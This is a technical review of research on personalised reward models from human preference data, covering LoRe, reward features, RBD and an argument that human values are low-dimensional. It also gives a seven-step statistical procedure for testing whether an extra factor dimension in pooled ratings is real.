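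An error in the released code undermines the PRISM result, which would otherwise be the best evidence for stable personal differences because it involves the most people. For new raters alone, LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy after about four comparisons each, ten points above the shared model. But Eldagla and colleagues found that the code that prepares the data stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected one. A model could then pick the winner by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They also found that the code used a column from an internal layer instead of the pretrained model's reward direction.

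Eldagla and colleagues write that, according to private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, the formatting error affected LoRe's published accuracies. It is unclear how, because the error should let a single shared model reach 98% too, yet Bose and colleagues report 62.5% for the shared model and 71.0% for LoRe. Their experiments must have differed from the released code. But the gain disappears in the corrected data, so the 71.0% shouldn't count as evidence about raters.

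### Reward features learned from simulated raters

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same weighted sum but also retrain the language model so that the features can adapt to differences between raters. The weights can be negative. They simulated raters on UltraFeedback's prompts and answers so that they would know in advance how the raters differed. They computed 13 properties of each answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words also appear in the prompt. Each simulated rater likes or dislikes each property, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different raters.

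The researchers usually trained on 60 raters and then tested on 500 new ones. A single shared model predicted 62.6% of the new raters' choices. The results with 32 learned features depended heavily on how many comparisons each new rater provided:

| Comparisons from each new rater | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

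With five or fewer comparisons, personal weights did worse than the shared model, even though the raters differed greatly by design. This is another reason to doubt that LoRe gained ten points on PRISM from about four comparisons per person, although LoRe's restrictions on the weights would reduce the harm from noise.

The number of learned features is also a poor estimate of the number of planted ones. Accuracy held up under strong disagreement only with 32 or more learned features, over twice the 13 planted features that determined every choice. The network may need several imperfect features to approximate one property, such as the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt.

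Barreto and colleagues also tested their method with eight or ten reward models as raters, keeping only comparisons on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Each reward model reflects the average of many people's judgements, so neither experiment measures how individuals differ.

Their mathematical result concerns how to divide a data budget between raters. Suppose m raters each provide n comparisons. For a fixed model, with probability 1 − δ, the gap between the average loss in the data and in the whole population is at most

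[g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))] / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ).

A is the average variance of the loss within a rater's comparisons, and B is the variance of the average loss between raters. Collecting more comparisons from each rater reduces only the A/n term. With a budget of 6,000 comparisons, A = 0.1, B = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.075 for 60 raters with 100 comparisons each, 0.021 for 600 raters with ten each, and 0.012 for 6,000 raters with one each.

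Under the formula, it is therefore best to have as many raters as possible. But an analyst testing for stable differences needs more than one choice from each rater, so that weights estimated from some choices can be checked against the rater's other choices.

### Separating shared and personal preferences

A personalised model can beat a pretrained one just by learning what all the raters in a dataset have in common. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to separate this from personal differences. It splits each person's weights into two parts,

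w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u belongs to one person. The training penalises large values of each part separately. Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves one reward model for all raters, and the change in accuracy measures what the personal parts contribute.

The main test used 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment, each of whom had made at least 50 comparisons (the median was 225). The embeddings came from Skywork's frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model, which predicted 64.0% of held-out choices on its own. RBD beat it by 3.0 percentage points at every rank from K = 1 to K = 20. LoRe, trained on the same corrected data, was 3.2 points below it.

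RBD predicted 67% of the held-out comparisons and LoRe predicted 61%, but this gap is not evidence about raters. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the training comparisons, compared with 72.5% for RBD, so its much lower held-out score shows that it had memorised its training data. The researchers ran LoRe without its penalty term and attribute the gap to RBD's penalties.

Deleting all the personal parts changed RBD's accuracy by −0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across ranks and runs, so the entire gain over the pretrained model came from the shared direction. At K = 1, the test could hardly have shown otherwise, because every person's reward is a multiple of the same direction. A personal weight then changes a person's predictions only if it reverses all of them, which happened in 13 of 1,000 cases. The results at higher ranks are more informative because people could differ in ways other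 than a full reversal.

Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the penalty on personal parts had hidden real differences between raters. They tried nine penalty strengths, including no penalty, and found no gain. They also found no gain among the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

Another test fitted the shared part to 140 raters and then estimated personal parts for 60 new raters. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 63.8% for the pretrained model.

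| Comparisons from each new rater | With personal part | Change from shared direction alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

Personal parts made predictions slightly worse on average, most clearly when they rested on few comparisons.

### Checking what is stable

A person's full direction can look stable when only the part shared across people is stable. When the researchers refitted the model on different splits of the data, each person's full direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.865 between fits (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The shared direction alone had the same similarity. An analyst who looked only at the full directions could therefore report that individual tastes are reproducible, even though the personal parts added nothing reproducible.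 Testing for stable individual differences requires comparing each person's deviation from the shared direction, V δ_u, between fits.

The reverse mistake is also possible, because different vectors can make nearly the same predictions. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 raters in half and fitted a shared direction to each half. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but the scores they produced correlated at 0.92, and one half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did.

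A direction that is stable among raters in one dataset may not apply to those in another. The shared direction from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, less than the pretrained model's 63.6%.

Naming the shared direction is even less reliable. The researchers used pairs of texts written by an AI model to build directions for 11 concepts, such as confidence, fluency and safety. Seven were more similar to the shared direction than chance would explain, but none had a cosine similarity to it above 0.08. When a different model wrote the texts for six of the concepts, the new directions had an average similarity of only 0.67 to the old ones, and the direction for repetition pointed partly the opposite way.

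The 11 concepts also overlap. Their effective rank, a measure that would equal 11 if they were all at right angles, is 3.48.

### How a constraint on the weights changes K

Suppose raters disagree only about length. A model that allows negative weights can represent this with one direction (K = 1), giving people who like long answers a positive weight and people who like short ones a negative weight. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so with one direction it has to rank answers in the same order for everyone. To represent the same disagreement, it needs a second direction pointing the opposite way (K = 2).

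With one direction, the LoRe model predicted 50.9% of simulated raters' choices and the RBD model predicted 89.0%. With two directions, LoRe predicted 88.8%.

K + 1 directions with non-negative weights can produce whatever K directions can with signed weights, so requiring non-negative weights doesn't generally double the number of directions needed. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane can produce any other direction in that plane with non-negative weights.

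The two models can also have the same K. If everyone likes accuracy but people disagree about length, the signed model needs dimensions for accuracy and length, while the non-negative model can use "accurate and long" and "accurate and short". Both have K = 2, even though raters disagree only about length. In both examples and both models, the personal deviations span one dimension, so the number of dimensions they span is a better count of disagreement than K.

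### Planting differences to test the method

If a method finds no personal differences, there may be none, or the method may be unable to detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore planted such differences in two datasets. For the first, they simulated 60 raters, each of whom likes some of ten concepts and dislikes others. An AI model wrote 1,200 answers, 20 for each prompt, and every simulated rater judged answers from the same pool. If each rater had judged answers written only for them, a single direction could have picked the preferred answer by detecting whom it was written for.

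On held-out prompts, a rater's own direction predicted their choices more accurately than another rater's did, by 40 percentage points on average over four runs. The same comparison gave a difference of about zero on PRISM and Community Alignment. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52.2% of choices, while the raters' own directions predicted 91.1%. RBD can therefore find personal differences when they are this large.

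Although the experiment planted ten concepts, RBD reached 89.0% accuracy with one signed direction, so a single axis with people at both ends explains most of these choices. Accuracy stopped rising at K = 4. The concepts overlap, so four may be close to the number of substantially different directions among them. But using the K that predicts best to estimate the number of planted concepts would give the wrong answer in both experiments, four instead of ten here and at least 32 instead of 13 in the experiment by Barreto and colleagues.

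Predicting raters' choices is also easier than identifying individual raters. RBD matched only about half of the simulated raters to their own planted direction rather than to someone else's.

For the second test, the researchers modified PRISM's real embedding differences. They chose a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and added an artificial one that was positive for one group of raters and negative for the other. Each person had 15 comparisons. Accuracy rose from 0.54 without the artificial signal to 0.83 with it. With the signal, personal directions reached 0.88, and one direction for everyone reached 0.57. Fifteen comparisons per person can be enough to detect this kind of difference between raters.

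But even the weakest planted signal was half as long as a typical difference between two answers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a difference typically has a component of 1/64 of its length along a randomly chosen direction, so the planted signal was about 32 times larger than normal. Accuracy was still 0.83 when the signal was made eight times stronger. The method had evidently reached its ceiling at the weakest strength tested, so the experiment can't show how small a signal would have to be for the method to miss it.

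Without the planted signal, personal directions were right 54% of the time, three percentage points less often than a single direction for everyone. This kind of comparison could therefore reveal a real difference between people only if the difference were large enough to make up that gap.

### How much the null result rules out

Too few comparisons per person could plausibly explain finding nothing in PRISM, but this is less plausible for Community Alignment, where the median rater made 225 comparisons. Even there, averaging accuracy over all choices makes a real disagreement look small. Suppose 18% of raters hold a minority taste that decides 5% of their comparisons. Predicting all of those comparisons correctly would raise overall accuracy by at most 0.18 × 5 = 0.9 percentage points.

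That example is close to a known case, in which about the same share of Community Alignment raters prefer paragraphs to lists. Movva and colleagues improved predictions by about 1% by giving each rater a personal weight for this one feature. RBD's results varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so a gain of that size should have been visible. The two studies used different samples and embeddings, but RBD most likely missed a small, real difference that is easier to find when the analyst knows which feature to test.

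The frozen embeddings may be part of the reason. Skywork's reward model learned to give each answer one score for everyone, and that training didn't require it to preserve information about what people disagree on. The planted signals can't test this explanation, because the researchers created both inside the embedding space. Recovering them shows that RBD can find a difference the embeddings contain.

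Barreto and colleagues have more direct evidence. They fitted personal weights to features from a model trained without rater identities, and accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as the shared model's 62.6%. Features trained with rater identities reached 70.5% on the same test. The features trained without identities may have lacked the relevant information, or ten comparisons per person may have been too few to estimate 1,024 weights.

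The sample of raters matters too. A taste that 2% of people share would appear in about four of 200 raters, too few to learn a direction from. The reported variation between runs doesn't include how much results would change with a different sample of 200 people. People who complete at least 50 comparisons may also differ from those who complete fewer. And no model can learn that raters disagree about something if the paired answers don't differ on it, which is a greater concern for PRISM than for Community Alignment.

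The study is good evidence that personal weights on Skywork's embeddings don't produce large gains, at least for these raters. Eldagla and colleagues say their result concerns what RBD can recover and doesn't establish that individual preferences are absent. Roughly a third of held-out choices remain unpredicted, and careless errors, unrecorded context and personal taste could all contribute.

### The argument that human values are low-dimensional

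The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that each person's values must have few dimensions, because evolution could adjust behaviour through small genetic changes only if motivation passed through a few simple channels in the brain. It adds that AI systems could hardly learn human values if those values had many dimensions. The post expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

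The numbers come from a formula by Abbeel and Ng for learning a person's goals from examples of their behaviour. With k features in the reward, the required number of examples is

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where ε is the permitted error, δ the chance of failure, and γ how heavily the person weighs the future. With the post's values of ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, ten features require about 120 million examples, and 1,000 features require about 21 billion. The post concludes that complex values would be unlearnable.

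This doesn't follow, because the formula gives a number of examples guaranteed to be enough, and learning may still succeed with fewer. By the post's reasoning, most preference datasets would be too small for learning even ten-dimensional values, since they contain far fewer than 120 million comparisons.

The post also cites Luo and colleagues' principal components, but these mainly describe how answers vary, not what people value.

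A small number of directions in an embedding doesn't imply that values are simple. One reader of the post pointed out that a few directions inside a language model can control whether it behaves well or badly across many subjects. Another replied that a model probably also has a single direction for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien with one number. The direction only has meaning because the rest of the model already represents the concept. Similarly, RBD's shared direction gives each answer one score, but it depends on an embedding from a model with 8 billion parameters.

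The number of dimensions on which people differ is separate from the number they use to judge outputs. People could have complicated values and agree on nearly all of them, or judge everything by one quality and disagree about whether it is good. A low K in a model of raters therefore couldn't confirm the post's claim.

The post proposes a test in which an analyst collects comparisons on questions about values and plots how well a model predicts further choices as the number of comparisons, N, grows. If values have k dimensions, the curve should flatten when N is between order k log k and order k². For k = 10, the post's estimate is about 150 comparisons.

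That range is too wide to determine the number of dimensions. Even without unknown constants in front of the two expressions, a curve that flattens at 150 comparisons could mean 12 dimensions (12² = 144) or 41 (41 × ln 41 = 152). Barreto and colleagues tested simulated raters whose choices depend on exactly 13 properties, so their results provide a check. Most of the improvement came within the first 30 comparisons, which would suggest about four dimensions instead of 13, going by the post's example of 150 comparisons for ten dimensions. The model had already learned its features from other raters, so the curve mainly measured how quickly it could fit a new person's weights.

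## A procedure for testing a suspected dimension

An analyst who finds an extra component in a pooled table of ratings can use the seven tests below to check whether raters really respond to a second thing. The tests start with the one that takes the least effort. Any of them can count against the dimension, but no single test can prove that it exists.

The sign-reversal example needs two more scales to go through all seven steps. Raters now score compliance on two scales and quality on two, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on both types of prompt. On harmless prompts, every pair of scales correlates at 0.8. On dangerous prompts, each compliance scale correlates with each quality scale at −0.8, and the other correlations stay at 0.8. In an equal mix of the two types, the correlations between compliance and quality cancel. The eigenvalues of the pooled correlation matrix are then 1.8, 1.8,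 0.2 and 0.2, and the second 1.8 corresponds to the suspected dimension.

### Test 1: refit within each context

The analyst lists every recorded conditioning variable, such as prompt type, instructions and rater group, then subtracts each context's mean from every scale. The analyst also repeats the analysis in each context separately, because subtracting the means isn't enough. In the example the means are already zero, so pooling the adjusted ratings would still give two eigenvalues of 1.8. The separate analyses give one eigenvalue of 3.4 and three of 0.2 for both types of prompt, so one component accounts for 85% of the variance in each. A component that appears in the pooled analysis but in none of the separate ones comes from pooling.

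In *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, Strauss and Preacher apply this kind of split to data from 8,074 American pupils in 211 schools. Each pupil had four mathematics scores and four science scores, and differences between schools accounted for 27% to 36% of the variance in each score. The mathematics and science factors correlated at 0.99 between schools, so they were practically one dimension at that level, but the model for pupils within schools had two. An analysis that ignored schools found a general factor that seemed to account for 93% of the variance in total scores. They argue that this factor mixes differences between schools with differences between pupils.

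The contexts may also share only some dimensions. *Spectral decomposition-assisted multi-study factor analysis* (2025) counts the dimensions in each group, then looks for directions common to all groups. One way is to average the matrices that project onto each group's retained components. A direction that every group shares has an eigenvalue of 1 in the average. In the example, the retained component is the sum of all four scales on harmless prompts and compliance minus quality on dangerous ones. These two directions are at right angles, so the average has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and the contexts share no dimension.

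Refitting can't detect a conditioning variable that nobody recorded, or a halo effect, curve or rating cut-off that operates in every context. It also needs many rows in each context. With ten unrelated scales and 50 rows, noise alone produces a largest eigenvalue of about 2.1, so a real dimension can seem to vanish in contexts with few rows. Analysts should compare the size of the eigenvalue across contexts, not just check whether it passes a threshold.

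### Test 2: shuffle within contexts

Ordinary parallel analysis can't detect a pooling artefact, because it only rules out correlations that arise by chance. Correlations that come from pooling are real features of the pooled table, and more data only makes them clearer. With 2,000 rows of random data on four unrelated scales, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.09, so parallel analysis keeps both components in the example.

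Shuffling each column only within contexts preserves the context means. In the earlier mean-shift example, the scales were unrelated within each context, but the first pooled eigenvalue was 1.5. Shuffling across the whole table reduces it to about 1, so the factor seems real. Shuffling within contexts leaves it at about 1.5, so the factor doesn't exceed its benchmark and the analyst drops it.

A sign reversal passes even this test if the analyst looks only at pooled eigenvalues, because the shuffled scales are unrelated in every context. The analyst has to compare the eigenvalues separately for each context. The first eigenvalue, 3.4, is then well above its counterpart from the shuffled data, and the second, 0.2, is well below its counterpart.

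The shuffle is valid if the rows within a context are interchangeable when there is no signal. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) proves that a restricted set of shuffles can keep the false-positive rate exact when comparing two samples, but the proof does not cover counting components. *Blocked Cross-Validation* (2023) recommends subtracting the block effects first and shuffling what remains.

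If each prompt is its own context and has two answers, shuffling a column within the prompt either leaves the two ratings alone or swaps them, which reverses the sign of their difference. Shuffling within prompts is therefore the same as randomly flipping the signs of individual entries in a table of differences. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, developed sign flipping for tables in which some parts are noisier than others. Shuffling whole columns of such a table evens out the noise and makes the benchmark too low. In their illustration, ordinary parallel analysis finds eleven components where only one is real, while sign flipping finds one. If the noise is independent and symmetric around zero, requiring the real value to exceed those from all 19 flipped tables limits the chance of finding a component in pure noise to 1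 in 20.

Shuffling also has a problem with embeddings. Their coordinates have no fixed meaning, but the number of components kept depends partly on which coordinates are used. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) points out that rotating the coordinates leaves the real eigenvalues unchanged but can change the shuffled ones. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Shuffling leaves the eigenvalues at about 1.8 and 0.2, so no component exceeds its benchmark. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8. The real eigenvalues are still 1.8 and 0.2, but the shuffled ones are now about 1, so the analyst keeps a component.

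A real dimension can also fail the test. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proves that in certain models with many variables, parallel analysis reliably selects large components but misses smaller ones. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026), existing versions of the method are sensitive to large signals, which can hide weaker ones. One remedy is to remove each component after accepting it and test the next one on what remains.

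### Test 3: check whether the loadings are equal

Two contexts can each have one dimension without having the same one. Psychologists call the requirement that scales work the same way in every group measurement invariance. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* sets out three levels:

- Configural invariance means that every group has the same number of factors, measured by the same scales.
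- Metric invariance adds equal loadings.
- Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, where an intercept is the expected rating of an answer at the factor's mean.

Analysts fit these levels as increasingly strict models and stop when the fit gets clearly worse. The example passes the configural level but fails the metric one, because the loadings change with the type of prompt. All four are √0.8 = 0.89 on harmless prompts, but the quality loadings are −0.89 on dangerous ones. This counts against a second dimension, because a single factor whose loadings depend on the prompt explains all the correlations.

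The limit on how much worse the stricter model can fit and still be accepted is partly a convention. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* accepts the stricter model if two common measures of fit change little (CFI by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA by no more than 0.015), but notes that researchers don't agree on cut-offs. Likelihood-ratio tests avoid those cut-offs but flag trivial differences in large datasets.

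An analyst also needs to hold some scales fixed, because otherwise a change in the factor can't be distinguished from a change in all its scales. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses four such anchor items to compare Black and White respondents in American surveys. The choice of anchor affects the interpretation. In the example, quality reverses on dangerous prompts when compliance is the anchor, and compliance reverses when quality is. Both models fit equally well, but the second makes more sense because raters presumably still want good answers on those prompts and regard compliance as bad.

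Moderated factor analysis extends the test to continuous variables, such as a danger rating from 0 to 100. Each loading becomes a + bm, where m is the conditioning variable. If m is +1 for harmless prompts and −1 for dangerous ones, and quality is the anchor, one factor reproduces the correlations in both contexts, with a = 0.89 and b = 0 for quality, and a = 0 and b = 0.89 for compliance.

*Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) applies the method to a questionnaire, with prior mathematics achievement as the conditioning variable. It tests one item at a time by letting the item's loading and intercept depend on achievement while the other items serve as anchors. The model also lets achievement affect the factors. One standard deviation more achievement went with a mean 0.51 higher on one factor and a variance e^−0.166 = 0.85 times as large. Separating changes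 in the factors from changes in how items measure them is also useful for AI answers, because dangerous prompts might produce answers of lower average quality without changing how raters use the scales. *Multidimensional constructs and moderated linear and nonlinear factor analysis* (2025) extends the approach so that the correlations among three or more factors can also vary.

If the table has a column for each rater, a test can check whether groups of raters have different loadings. *Tests for Group-Specific Heterogeneity in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2021) estimates the loadings, then shuffles them among the groups to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. The result is approximate because the loadings are themselves estimates.

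Human and AI raters should count as separate groups until they pass the test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models completed a personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers lacked the five-factor structure of human responses even where a standard reliability measure was acceptable. *Rating the Raters* (2026) finds a smaller discrepancy in annotations of hate speech. The relative spacing of the milder items was similar in human and AI annotations, but two of the more severe items ranked differently.

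Equal loadings rule out only the explanation that the scales work differently in different contexts. They don't show that a dimension is a property of the answers, because a halo effect could have the same loadings in every context.

### Test 4: simulate one dimension plus the context

If a conditioning variable explains the extra component, data simulated from one dimension and that variable should contain the component too. To test this, the analyst estimates the loadings within each context, simulates a table for each context with as many rows as the real data has, pools the tables and records the eigenvalues.

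In the example, the simulation gives each answer one score. Compliance rises with the score on every prompt, while quality rises on harmless prompts and falls on dangerous ones. The expected pooled eigenvalues are again 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. With 2,000 rows, sampling error would mostly put the second eigenvalue between 1.67 and 1.80. The observed value lies in that range, so it is not evidence for another dimension. A value above nearly all the simulated ones would be.

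Leaving out the context gives the opposite answer. A one-factor model of the pooled table can explain the compliance scales or the quality scales but not both, so it predicts a second eigenvalue of about 1. Achim describes two methods, revised parallel analysis and comparison data, that simulate tables with one factor, then two, and so on, until the real eigenvalues are typical of the simulated ones. Both would add a second factor here because neither simulation includes the prompt type, although they are better benchmarks than random tables, which contain no factors.

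The simulation also has to use realistic values for the share of variance between clusters and the correlations between within-cluster factors. Strauss and Preacher simulated 24 variables with four factors within clusters and one factor between them, then fitted a model that ignored the clusters. The general factor's average loading was 0.59 when 30% of the variance lay between clusters and the within-cluster factors correlated at 0.35, and 0.68 when 10% lay between clusters and those factors correlated at 0.70.

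The design shows where these loadings come from. The factors explain 64% of the variance at each level, so in the first case the cluster factor contributes 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.19 and the correlated factors contribute 0.70 × 0.64 × 0.35 = 0.16, for a total of 0.35, the square of 0.59. In the second case, the contributions are 0.06 and 0.40. Clusters therefore account for 55% of the general factor in the first case but only 14% in the second, where the factor is larger, so a large general factor is not in itself a sign of pooling.

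A successful simulation shows that the context could produce the extra component, but not that it did. An analyst who adjusts the simulated context until the eigenvalues match learns very little. Simulating a real second dimension, in the same way as the planted differences between raters, is also a useful check that the procedure would detect one.

### Test 5: replicate with a different mix

A real dimension should reappear with new raters and new prompts. The usual way to compare the loadings a₁, a₂, … from one sample with the loadings b₁, b₂, … from another is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

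φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²).

Tucker's congruence coefficient is 1 if the loadings are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers commonly treat values between 0.85 and 0.94 as fair similarity and values above 0.95 as equality. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes most cut-offs as rules of thumb and finds significance tests only moderately useful, because they often give significant results even for factors known to differ.

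Two quite different factors can have a high congruence coefficient if all their loadings are positive. In the earlier five-scale example, the content factor had loadings of 0.88 on three scales and 0.17 on the other two. Its congruence with a factor that loads equally on all five is 2.98 / √(5 × 2.38) = 0.86, which conventionally counts as fairly similar.

Replication can also confirm an artefact. In the sign-reversal example, a second sample with an equal mix of prompts would again contain separate compliance and quality factors, with a congruence near 1. The analyst has to change the mix:

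| Share of harmless prompts | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 3.4 | 0.2 |

A second eigenvalue that depends this strongly on the mix is evidence against the dimension, and so is low congruence between contexts. Here, the first component for harmless prompts has a congruence of 0 with the first component for dangerous prompts.

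Each component needs its own comparison, as *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI* (Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow, 2025) shows. Gürkan and colleagues had three AI models rate 120 faces on 13 traits and compared the components with those from human raters in 11 world regions. The first component had congruences of 0.97 or 0.98, but the second had only 0.65 to 0.79. They conclude that the AI models reproduce the human dimensions of trustworthiness and dominance, yet the second component falls below their own cut-off for a match in every region. The published coefficients for Gemini and Claude are all identical, although the two models' loadings differ. At least one set was probably copied by mistake, so the results shouldn't count as three independent replications.

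### Test 6: predict held-out judgements

A dimension that raters use should help predict judgements the analyst held out of fitting. The analyst should hold out whole prompts, and also whole raters if the claim is about people in general. Otherwise, the model can use similarities between answers to the same prompt or between ratings from the same person. Hong and colleagues mention bi-cross-validation, a variant that leaves out some rows and some columns together and predicts the missing block.

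Both models in the comparison must include the conditioning variable. Suppose the analyst predicts each of the four scales from the other three and averages the share of variance explained.

| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| One dimension, no context | 32% |
| Two dimensions, no context | 64% |
| One dimension, with context | 74% |
| Two dimensions, with context | 74% |

Without the context, adding the spurious dimension doubles the variance explained, because the model can predict each quality scale from the other one. Once the context is included, one dimension explains more variance than two did without it, and adding a second explains no more, which is evidence against the second dimension.

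This test can miss a real dimension if the dimension rarely decides a choice or if there is too little data to estimate its weight. It can also accept a useless dimension that only identifies the type of prompt, or one that helps only because any extra flexibility would have. Comparing the dimension with random directions helps detect the flexibility problem. Average accuracy can also hide how raters combine two attributes, as in the earlier example of helpfulness and safety, so the analyst should report accuracy separately for each context.

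### Test 7: plot one measure against another

Unlike principal component analysis and factor analysis, state-trace analysis doesn't assume straight-line relations. The analyst averages two measures in each of several conditions and plots one average against the other. Each point could represent one AI model's answers to one type of prompt. If a single latent variable determines both measures, the points lie on one curve, whatever its shape.

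In *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014) usually also assume that neither measure reverses direction as the latent variable increases. The curve must then either rise throughout or fall throughout. If the points break this pattern, either there are at least two latent variables or the assumption is wrong. Points on such a curve suggest one latent variable, but several could have changed together, so Dunn and colleagues recommend trying other manipulations.

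Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, argue that the extra assumption is unnecessary and throws away information. They distinguish four plots:

- a single curve that only rises or only falls
- a single curve that changes direction
- two separate curves
- a scatter that fills a region.

The first two are consistent with one varying quantity. Two curves can arise when one quantity varies within each group and another differs between the groups. A scatter can arise when two quantities vary throughout.

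In the sign-reversal example, plotting compliance against quality gives two lines. If average scores on the latent variable range from −1 to 1, compliance and quality go from (−0.89, −0.89) to (0.89, 0.89) on harmless prompts and from (−0.89, 0.89) to (0.89, −0.89) on dangerous ones. A second dimension that varied freely among the answers would fill the area between the lines. The test that requires a steady curve would reject a single latent variable in both cases, but the two lines show that the second factor is the prompt type. For raters who like medium-length answers, plotting length against quality gives a single curve that rises and falls, which doesn't require a second dimension.

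The analyst needs enough answers per condition to keep noise from scattering the points. Ashby and Bamber stress that the plot shows how many quantities vary, not how many mental systems produce them. It therefore can't show whether raters have one preference for compliance that reverses or two preferences, one for help and one for safety.

*State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* (Titz, 2025) adapts the method to existing questionnaires. For each pair of items, Titz averages one item at each level of the other, fits the closest curve that never falls, and uses resampling to check whether the averages differ from the curve by more than chance would explain. In data from 618,000 people, 267 of 2,760 tests found a significant violation. One item, "I put little time and effort into my work", had a loading of 0.65 on its subscale after reverse scoring but conflicted with all 23 other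 items for conscientiousness. People who strongly agreed with it were more conscientious than those who merely agreed. Some of them may have misread the statement or may tend to choose the ends of any scale. A violation can therefore result from a problem with an item that isn't apparent from its loading, rather than from another trait.

For AI feedback, the conditions could be different instructions to raters. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* uses this design for human ratings of sentences, with instructions to judge either grammaticality or acceptability. Analysts could similarly compare ratings of the same AI answers for helpfulness and for overall quality.

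A one-dimensional result doesn't rule out a second dimension. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (2020) proves that latent variables that increase one another can eventually look like one factor in data from a single occasion. If thinking an answer is accurate makes it seem more helpful, and vice versa, the final ratings may not show that raters formed two impressions. Changing only the answer's accuracy and collecting ratings early might separate the two impressions.

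### When nobody recorded the context

Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that preference learning nearly always involves hidden context, so an analyst will often lack the context variable that most of these tests require. In the sign-reversal example, the pooled ratings still give some evidence of hidden context, because the squares of the compliance and quality scores correlate even though the scores themselves don't. The squares would also correlate if the scores were more spread out in some contexts than in others, so the correlation is a reason to investigate further but doesn't establish a sign reversal.

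Mixture models assume that the rows come from several unlabelled groups and estimate the groups and their loadings together. Clustering assigns rows or raters to groups before the loadings are estimated. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes each person with a list of numbers, z, instead of a group. One network estimates z from some of the person's choices, and the reward model uses z to score answers. The researcher chooses the length of z, so it doesn't show how many ways people differ.

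All these methods can produce spurious contexts. Take two unrelated, normally distributed scales and put a row in group 1 if both scores are on the same side of the mean, and in group 2 otherwise. The scales then correlate at 2/π ≈ 0.64 in group 1 and −0.64 in group 2. The grouping rule alone created this apparent sign reversal. Refitting within these groups would be circular, because the ratings determined which rows went into each group.

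New labels are safer if the people or AI model marking prompts as harmless or dangerous see only the prompts, not the answers or ratings. This avoids the inflated accuracy that Pitis and colleagues found when GPT-4 was told the winner. The labels must also be accurate. If 10% of the prompts in each group have the wrong label, the second eigenvalue within a group is 0.5 instead of 0.2. At 25%, it is 1.0, and most of the artefact has returned.

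Groups inferred from choices need a stricter check. The analyst should infer the groups from some of each person's choices, fix the assignments, and test whether they predict that person's remaining choices. Running the same procedure on simulated data with no groups shows how much apparent structure the procedure creates by itself. If the inferred groups predict the remaining choices no better in the real data than in the simulated data, the analyst should report that the context is unknown.

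### Matching symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| A factor disappears after subtracting context means | Contexts differ in their average ratings | Shuffle within contexts (Test 2) |
| The pool has two components but each context has one, with some loadings reversed | Sign reversal | Compare loadings, then simulate one dimension plus the context (Tests 3 and 4) |
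| Each context has one component, but on different scales | Raters change what they attend to | Compare loadings (Test 3), then collect prompts where both attributes matter |
| Parallel analysis keeps many components, and some rows are much noisier | Uneven noise | Flip signs or shuffle within contexts (Test 2) |
| The second component follows the square of the first | Raters prefer a middle value | Plot the measures and look for a single curve (Test 7) |
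| Lenient and strict questions form separate factors | Different rating cut-offs | Simulate one factor with the actual cut-offs (Test 4) |
| Unrelated scales share a factor | Rating habits or a halo effect | Subtract each rater's means (Test 1), then have different people rate different scales |
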